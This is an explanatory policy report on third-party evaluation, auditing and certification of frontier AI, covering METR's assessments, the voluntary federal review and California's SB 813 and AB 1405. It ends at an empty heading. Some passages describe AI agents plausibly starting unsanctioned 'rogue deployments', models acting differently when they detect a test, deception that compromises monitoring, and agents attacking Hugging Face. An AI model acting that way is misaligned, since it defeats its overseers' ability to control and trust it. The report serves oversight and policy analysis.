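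Private evaluators range from nonprofits such as METR to large contractors such as Booz Allen. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download and test. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for instance, how much a model's responses vary or how often it writes insecure software.

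### The voluntary federal review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a separate review of models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of these abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

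Suppose Wexholm is about to finish a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, Wexholm can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power companies that need time to repair their systems. Wexholm and the government would choose these partners together. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners also get early access.

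Wexholm can also decline to take part. The order doesn't authorize any mandatory license or clearance for new models, and it doesn't specify any assessment result that would stop a release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

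It is hard to know what the review involves. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the details were final but didn't explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before a briefing the next day. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

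The day before, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, had asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. They also said Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules. A White House official told Curi that the companies understand what the framework requires, but that doesn't help anyone outside those companies.

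Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train its model to do well on them. That doesn't justify secrecy about how long the review takes, who sees the results or what happens if they are bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI companies for money. This would take some time, but it would give the agencies a second opinion without making the test public.

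Even if the review works well, it covers only hacking, so a model could go through it without anyone checking whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

### A pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined how four developers use AI agents in their own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing about or permitting it.

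Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how the companies use and monitor AI. METR considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start such a deployment. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

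The pilot assessed companies rather than a product at release, so it could cover models that no customer had used. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

But METR acknowledges that the pilot involved compromises. Any company could have left without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could remove private details, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with them. METR's main finding is unflattering to the industry, which suggests that these compromises didn't remove everything uncomfortable.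 Still, a lack of criticism of a particular company is only weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticize.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its deepest published assessment of a single company, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than regulators and Anthropic expect.

The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 137 days of work on one question. By comparison, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a company's whole management system takes 17.5 days when it covers 175 people in several roles, according to Sensiba's figures.

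METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

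*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, so they have to rely on its judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

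METR's access revealed something the public couldn't have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding 2 "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

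### Grading an auditor's confidence

A three-week test and a three-year inspection can both end with "we found no serious problems". *Frontier AI Auditing*, by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and researchers from many other organizations, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such assessments apart. The cost estimates come from the same paper, which calls them very uncertain.

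| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings; safety records; staff from several departments | Problems in parts not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
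| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows about | Several million dollars a year |

A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. If the scheme is widely adopted, some companies will probably advertise "AAL-2" as a safety rating, so a buyer should ask for the conclusion along with the level.

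Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They did not expect the two highest levels to be feasible before 2027, even with heavy investment. Some of them work for organizations that assess AI, including METR and AIUC, and would gain from more demand for audits. But in their table they are unusually open about what each kind of audit can't find.

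METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic matched AAL-2 in some ways, such as its length and its use of interviews and internal data. But METR addressed only one question and didn't have the access to models that AAL-2 calls for, so the assessment falls somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

### Could such work support a safety certificate?

A general-purpose model has many uses, so testers have to choose what to try. Suppose they want to cover 50 dangerous tasks in 20 languages, with ten sets of tools and 30 ways of disguising a request. That makes 300,000 combinations, even if each is tested only once. They will run a small sample, which may miss the dangerous ones.

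Clean results are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get weapons instructions from Wexholm's model and all fail, a rule of thumb for error rates gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is no more than about one in 1,000. If criminals make 50,000 attempts a month, about 50 could still succeed. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success. These estimates also assume that criminals' attempts resemble the testers', but anyone who finds a trick that works can repeat and share it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

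A test also becomes less useful once a model solves nearly every task in it, because it no longer shows how much more the model can do. Harder tasks take longer to write and grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

After the assessment, Wexholm can change what people are able to do with the product without altering the model itself, by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users to another version. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". They also warn that auditors may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier version that the company uses internally, or find strong protection around the public service while the model's parameters sit on a poorly guarded server. Someone who stole the parameters could run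 the model without any of Wexholm's filters.

The last obstacle is that nobody has agreed on a pass mark. A government can choose a number, as China did with its 90% rule for chatbot answers. For severe risks, people would have to agree on how much extra help with a weapon is too much, and how certain an evaluator must be. METR and Anthropic couldn't fully agree on whether models had crossed one of Anthropic's own thresholds. Suppose a certificate required that AI must not have doubled the speed of a company's research. METR's estimate of 1.9 would pass, but the true figure could well be above 2. Officials would have to decide whether to grant the certificate despite that uncertainty, and more testing might not resolve it.

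### What a narrower certificate could say

These obstacles rule out certifying a frontier model as "safe", but evaluators could still certify narrower claims. One could certify that a single version of Wexholm's model, tested over four weeks in March with its safeguards off, couldn't carry out a specified kind of cyberattack. Another could certify that Wexholm ran every test in its framework and waited for the results before releasing the model. Regulators already approve insulin software and driverless taxis for limited uses without claiming that they are safe in general.

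Such a certificate would need an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it sooner, such as a new model version or access to new tools. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For a product that changes every week, this would require automatic monitoring, which few evaluators have today.

Outside checks have already found mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. A certifier could have refused certification until Anthropic supplied better evidence.

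The main objection is that people will remember the certificate and forget its conditions. A customer who sees "independently certified" on a website may assume that someone checked everything, and the developer may be content not to correct them. Stating the limits on the certificate would help, though ISO/IEC 42001 certificates already do this and companies still overstate what they cover. This risk justifies controlling how companies advertise certificates, but not abandoning the checks.

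Certifying that a company followed its framework seems the most practical place to start, because auditors can check it from records and the answer doesn't change when the model gets a new tool. Certifying that a model lacks a dangerous ability can also work, but only while the model lacks it. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR accepted that the risk was low largely because other evidence indicated that the model couldn't yet automate research in key fields. Once a model has the ability, an evaluator has to certify that the safeguards work instead, and one new way around them can make the certificate wrong.

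## Deciding who may assess AI models

Anyone can currently offer to assess AI models, and a developer can hire whichever assessor it likes. In September 2026 California enacted two laws that begin to regulate assessors. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate expert assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and will make it illegal for unregistered auditors to sell certain audits. Neither law requires a developer to have its models assessed.

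| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor gets | Designation as an IVO | A registration number |
| Does an assessor need it? | No law yet requires it | Yes, for covered audits from January 1, 2029 |
| Does the state check competence first? | Yes, against published criteria | No |
| Legal deadline for the agency | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Governor's earlier deadline | May 1, 2027 | December 1, 2027 |
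| Main sanction | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

### How California will designate verifiers

SB 813 makes the Government Operations Agency responsible for designating who may assess AI models. The agency must decide what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them and when it will suspend or end a designation, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. In ISO's vocabulary, designation is closer to accreditation than to certification, because the state judges the assessor rather than the AI.

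The law leaves most of the detail to the agency, which must consider existing standards and hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies before it settles the criteria. The engineers know the technology well, but they would also help decide who may examine their employers.

SB 813 sets a deadline for the rules but not for the first designation. Governor Gavin Newsom moved that deadline up to May 1, 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency will also need time to review applications, so a developer probably can't hire a designated IVO before the middle of 2027.

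Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its standards, its methods and any changes in funding or governance that affect its independence. It doesn't have to name the developers it assessed or disclose what it found, so legislators won't necessarily learn whether any company's models are safe.

### What counts as a covered audit

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If Wexholm, the hypothetical frontier developer, hires a firm to check whether it follows its published safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to do, that is probably a covered audit. If Wexholm instead asks the firm to test whether its model can break into a computer network, the test probably isn't covered, because it assesses the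 model's abilities rather than a control that state law requires.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit probably isn't covered either, since no California law generally requires companies to follow that standard. But a certifier that offered to check compliance with SB 53 during the same visit would need to register.

Legislators considered broader definitions. One version of SB 813 covered audits of whether a model itself met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Another included any assessment under an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final definition is easier to apply because auditors have long experience of checking controls, but it leaves most tests for dangerous abilities outside the registration requirement.

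SB 813 also leaves unclear whether organizations such as METR, which test models and review developers' risk reports, can register as IVOs. The bill defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But under another clause, an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register. Legislators apparently wanted to let specialist testers register, but the agency should confirm this in its criteria.

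### What a registered auditor must do

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and provides its contact details, any certifications, the California laws it audits under, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information, except for trade secrets, and issues the auditor a number.

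The agency doesn't have to test an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number. It must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must display the number in all advertising for covered audits, so customers will probably see it far more often than the disclaimer.

The rules become more demanding once the auditor starts work. The audit team must collectively have the skills for the job and follow widely recognized industry standards, where suitable ones exist. The auditor then gives the client a signed report that covers:

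- the scope, the results and the evidence for them
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the client has followed its own safety protocols, if they fall within the scope
- anything the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor must not suggest solutions, so a California auditor's report may be more useful to the client. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a buyer who wants to rely on a covered audit should ask the developer for the full report and read its limitations first.

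Newsom's order requires the agency to open the registry and start issuing numbers by December 1, 2027. The order doesn't change the date the ban on unregistered audits begins, January 1, 2029, so registration will be voluntary for 13 months.

### Independence from the developer

Under both laws, a developer may pay its own assessor. SB 813 lets an IVO charge "reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether an IVO reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control.

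Suppose Wexholm offers an IVO $500,000 for an assessment and another $100,000 if the findings are favorable. The bonus would be illegal, but Wexholm could hire the same IVO every year for as long as it liked the results, without putting that condition in a contract. If Wexholm provided half of the IVO's income, the hope of another contract could influence the findings more than a bonus would. The agency could limit the share of an IVO's income that comes from one client, though SB 813 doesn't require it to.

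AB 1405 has more specific rules for covered audits. An auditor can't have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. An auditor also can't evaluate its own work. For example, a consultant that designed Wexholm's incident-reporting process could not later audit that process.

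Individual auditors can't look for a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who has worked for the client on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months after that work ends before joining the audit. For example, an engineer who ran Wexholm's safety tests until March 2028 couldn't join an audit of those tests until March 2029, but could audit another developer immediately.

The rules are weaker for people moving in the other direction, from auditor to client. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version bars this only during the audit. An auditor could finish an audit on Friday and apply for a job with the client on Monday. Because frontier developers pay so well, this gives auditors a reason not to upset them. A longer ban, though, might deter some of the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

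### The exemption for accountants

Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California must register too, but they can meet AB 1405's requirements on independence and the contents of reports by following their existing professional standards. These include the state's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. Their reports must still address the subjects that AB 1405 requires.

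This avoids giving accountants two overlapping sets of rules, and many covered audits will resemble the work they already do for SOC 2 reports. But a buyer can't tell from the profession's general duty to be competent whether a particular team understands machine learning. If Wexholm hires a large accounting firm, the buyer should still ask who on the team has assessed AI before.

The exemption may also give accounting firms a commercial advantage, because they can use rules they already know, while small specialist firms must interpret new, untested requirements.

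### What happens to an auditor that breaks the rules

Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website. Auditors can't stop their employees from doing so or punish them for it. If the agency investigates and finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general or another authority. The auditor must first get written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem.

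If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the rules, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

AB 1405 sets no fines. From 2029, removal from the registry would put a specialist in covered audits out of business, but a large firm could continue with its other work. The state can't remove someone who never registered, so it would have to rely on other laws to punish that person for an illegal audit.

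Under SB 813, the agency's procedures for ending an IVO's designation must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements in an application, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, among other matters. Cybersecurity is especially important because an IVO's computers may hold details of unreleased models or methods for getting around their safeguards.

### Why no developer has to hire an IVO

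SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit before developing, deploying or operating AI in California. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Neither law would prevent Wexholm from releasing its next model without an outside assessment.

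Some developers will volunteer for assessment because customers or insurers ask them to. An early version of SB 813 also offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits, but legislators removed this incentive.

A state can benefit from designating assessors before it requires assessments. If California later makes assessment compulsory, the agency will already have criteria and perhaps some qualified IVOs. The EU legislated the requirement first, and had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI partly because the arrangements for assessment were late.

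### What Newsom's advisers recommended

Newsom's order also told the agency to consult national experts about making California's rules stricter. It asked whether the state should:

- place IVOs inside large frontier developers to conduct periodic audits
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly checking that it works
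- make developers report more incidents in which they lose control of a model

The four experts included Gillian Hadfield, who helped propose a national registry of large AI models in 2023, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, are much more ambitious than the September laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

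The agency also recommends that developers plan how to shut down their models and have these plans verified. It recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

State-set standards would address a weakness of SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own limits. An IVO could then find that Wexholm had fully followed its own framework but failed the state's standard. But someone would still have to write standards for dangers that are hard to measure. A standard for "all AI companies" would also need to distinguish Wexholm from a small company such as Pellworth, which only ranks job applicants.

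The emergency power raises similar problems. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses what evidence would justify a shutdown, who would have authority to order it and whether anyone would have tested the procedure beforehand. An IVO could help test the procedure, but officials would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

The Legislature would have to pass most of these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, the nonprofit that developed the AI Assurance Levels, wanted Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers.

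### A federal license for assessors, or none

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also relies on IVOs but would go further than California's laws. The July text, U.S. House's *The Frontier Act* (2026), would require IVOs to have a federal license and the largest developers to undergo yearly audits, so licensed IVOs would have guaranteed customers. In California, an organization could be designated as an IVO and then find that no developer wants to hire it.

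The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so Wexholm couldn't avoid the audits by training a model to just below the threshold and then improving it in a second stage.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the bill. The bill's sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, had produced a revised version by early December, but Congress had not passed it.

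Anthropic circulated a different proposal in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Under this draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

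Without licenses, evaluators could start work immediately, and officials could not exclude those they dislike. But a developer could hire an evaluator with weak methods that nobody had checked in advance. Weak methods would matter even more if a court had to decide whether to block a model, because the judge would probably rely heavily on evaluators' evidence. If an evaluator's tests missed a danger, the government could be left without a case.

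A new Virginia law only tells a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and what effect it would have, according to PolicyRisk's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations*.

### Britain starts with the people

The British government decided instead to begin by certifying the people who assess AI. In the *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which it published in September 2025, its technology department also considered certifying their methods and accrediting the firms they work for. But certifiers and accreditation bodies need an agreed standard to judge a method or firm against, and many of the standards for assessing AI were still missing or immature.

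The department therefore planned to bring professional bodies and other organizations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills that assessors need. This work could lead to a professional certificate or register. In the roadmap, the department also promised £11 million to develop new ways to assess AI.

The reasoning is sound for tests of frontier models, where methods change quickly and a detailed standard could soon become outdated. It is less convincing for audits of management systems. UKAS accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 two months after the roadmap appeared, which shows that accreditation can work when a suitable standard exists.

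Even an honest, skilled assessor can't show that a model is safe if nobody has invented a good enough test. The assessor may also work for a firm that needs the developer's business, and certifying assessors individually wouldn't remove that pressure.

### Who should choose the assessor?

Under SB 813, the developer chooses. If California designates five IVOs and one gains a reputation for being lenient, Wexholm can hire that one.

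The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI rest entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors that developers select. This slightly overstates the case, because government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, though the developer usually decides whether to take part in those tests.

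A regulator could choose the assessor instead, perhaps by drawing lots. With a simple lottery, a cybersecurity firm might be chosen to assess biological risks, so the regulator would need a separate list of qualified assessors for each kind of risk. Some lists might include only one or two assessors.

Someone also has to decide what an assessment covers. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center does not oppose assessment, but its warning applies to any system in which developers set the scope. Wexholm could commission an excellent independent study of whether its model helps with cyberattacks, without examining whether the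 model gives dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis. The public would then learn nothing from the study about the second problem.

### Who should pay?

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the assessor directly, but this makes the assessor dependent on the company it judges. Experiments with pollution auditors in India suggest that such dependence can affect what auditors report.

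An assessor that refuses payment from developers can still depend on them. METR accepts no fees from developers, but its investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Few nonprofits could easily pay that much themselves. The investigators used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

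The Federation's proposed clearinghouse would fund evaluators as well as accredit them. A compulsory levy could finance such a body. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year into a common fund, it could buy 40 assessments a year at $500,000 each, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit. Wexholm would still pay, but it couldn't reward or punish an assessor by changing the amount.

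A levy would need legislation and someone to decide how to spend the money. Until then, California's ban on payments that depend on the assessment's result is a useful minimum, though assessors may still worry about losing next year's contract.

### Who should approve the assessors?

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wants the state to designate private assessors. Fathom and McNerney's office describe the law as the first state framework of its kind, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman welcomed the November recommendations, saying "the time for navel-gazing is over." Freedman is right that the state can start before every technical question has an answer, but the agency will have to revise its criteria often, as SB 813 requires when technology or best practices change.

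Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. An industry body could attract people with current technical knowledge. But the companies might also use it to keep out their harshest critics, so a government agency would need to supervise it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

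Government approval of evaluators also carries a political risk. Officials could deny approval to a capable evaluator because they dislike its views, or grant it to a weak one with better connections. Curi reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Published criteria and a right to appeal would make biased decisions harder. The criteria should also cover funding from donors with strong views, since donors, like developers, may want to influence a result.

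ANAB, UKAS and similar bodies already accredit audit firms as certifiers. This limits politicians' involvement, but the available standards mostly cover management systems and general laboratory work. AB 1405's ban on auditors evaluating their own work fits the view of Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). If several governments respond by each requiring their own approval, an evaluator could spend much of its time on applications. SB 813 is meant to limit this by directing the agency to follow existing audit standards and accept similar reports prepared for other purposes, where practicable.

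### What should assessors be allowed to see?

Neither of California's two laws gives assessors a right of access. Wexholm could let an auditor read its safety policy but refuse access to its test logs, its internal models or the staff who approved a release. An auditor under AB 1405 would have to report important gaps but couldn't make Wexholm fill them. By contrast, the EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a right of access to the high-risk systems they assess.

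Placing IVOs inside frontier developers, one of the ideas in Newsom's order, would make it easier to notice when a team skips a test or changes a limit. But it would help much less if Wexholm could still decide which meetings and files were open to the IVO. The IVO's staff might also become friendly with the people they assess, so the IVO should probably rotate them.

A law giving evaluators a right of access would have to specify terms they now negotiate by contract, such as which models and records they may see and whether they may disclose that the developer withheld something.

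Developers will have to settle some of these questions before California does. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). California's criteria for IVOs are due four months later, so the first auditors will probably have to negotiate their access with the companies that hire them.

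## How a voluntary certificate gains legal or commercial force

No law requires Larkfield, the hypothetical seller of customer-service agents, to get an AIUC-1 certificate. But a shop may refuse to buy an uncertified agent, an insurer may refuse to cover one, and a court may ask what the company did to prevent harm. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. American law gives AI certificates much less weight.

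### Writing a certificate into a contract

A customer can make a voluntary certificate binding by requiring it in the contract. If Larkfield promises a shop in their contract that it will stay certified and then loses its certificate, the shop can treat the loss as a breach, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

If a contract clause says only that the supplier must hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a certificate that leaves out the product sold would satisfy it. A better clause names the product and requires the supplier to share the full audit report and to tell the buyer when the certifier suspends the certificate or the model changes. Buyers should also check whether the contract caps damages. If Larkfield's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, a shop that pays $30,000 a year could recover only $30,000 of a $500,000 loss, whatever certificates Larkfield holds.

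From January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) generally voids contract clauses that would make Pellworth, the maker of applicant-ranking software, pay for an employer's own unlawful discrimination. The bill still lets both companies buy insurance.

### FedRAMP and the federal government

The US government is the biggest customer with a standard requirement for its suppliers. Its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Companies don't have to apply, but a cloud service without FedRAMP authorization is very hard to sell to those agencies.

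Under the older process, a company first needed an agency to sponsor it. A faster version called FedRAMP 20x drops that requirement, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) also began to give priority to chatbots and similar services for federal workers. To qualify, a service must:

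- offer business features such as single sign-on and access based on a user's role
- keep customers' data separate, so that nothing learned from it leaves their environment without permission
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- be available through GSA's purchasing program
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

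The plan was for ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the priority list, to finish the lowest level of authorization by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected to complete the first three authorizations at that level in January. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its API and ChatGPT Enterprise had reached the next level, Moderate, which is for data whose loss or exposure would do more serious harm.

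None of the five criteria concerns what the model says or can do. A GSA official quoted by MeriTalk accurately described authorized services as "vetted using FedRAMP's security standards". If a benefits office asks ChatGPT to summarize an applicant's file, the authorization gives the office good reason to think that outsiders can't read the file, but no reason to think that the summary will mention the applicant's disability.

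An agency that wants to know whether the summary is accurate has to test it. Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) reports that a 2022 law tells agencies to favor accepting an existing authorization, though they can still ask for more security measures. Agencies can also run their own accuracy trials before they buy, and should do so for work like this.

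### Insurance that depends on a certificate

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says the results of its AIUC-1 certification enabled "leading insurers" to cover what its customers' agents do, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something incorrect. The certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

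Such policies matter more if ordinary insurance stops covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Each insurer chooses whether to use the clauses, so a company can only tell from its own policy whether the exclusion applies. If it does, the company may be able to regain cover by getting a certificate.

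Insurers have many decades of claims about employees but very few claims about AI agents, so ElevenLabs overstates the similarity when it says its agents can now be insured "just like any other employee". Insurers need to know how often agents cause losses in use and how much each loss costs, which a count of failed tests doesn't show.

If an insurer covers 100 certified companies for a year and receives no claims, the true rate could still be as high as 3 claims per 100 companies a year, by the usual rule of thumb. If an average claim costs $2 million, the expected cost of each policy is between almost nothing and 0.03 × $2 million = $60,000. An insurer can't set an accurate premium from so wide a range. Nor can it work out a fair discount for certification, which would also require figures for similar companies without a certificate.

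AI losses may also arrive together, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and one bad update could produce claims from many customers in the same week. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. House fires, by contrast, mostly happen one at a time, so the premiums from other houses pay for each fire. Insurers can protect themselves against simultaneous AI claims with low limits and exclusions, so a customer needs to see the policy itself to learn the maximum payment, which harms it covers, and whether a change of model or a lapsed certificate ends coverage.

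### California's abandoned legal shield

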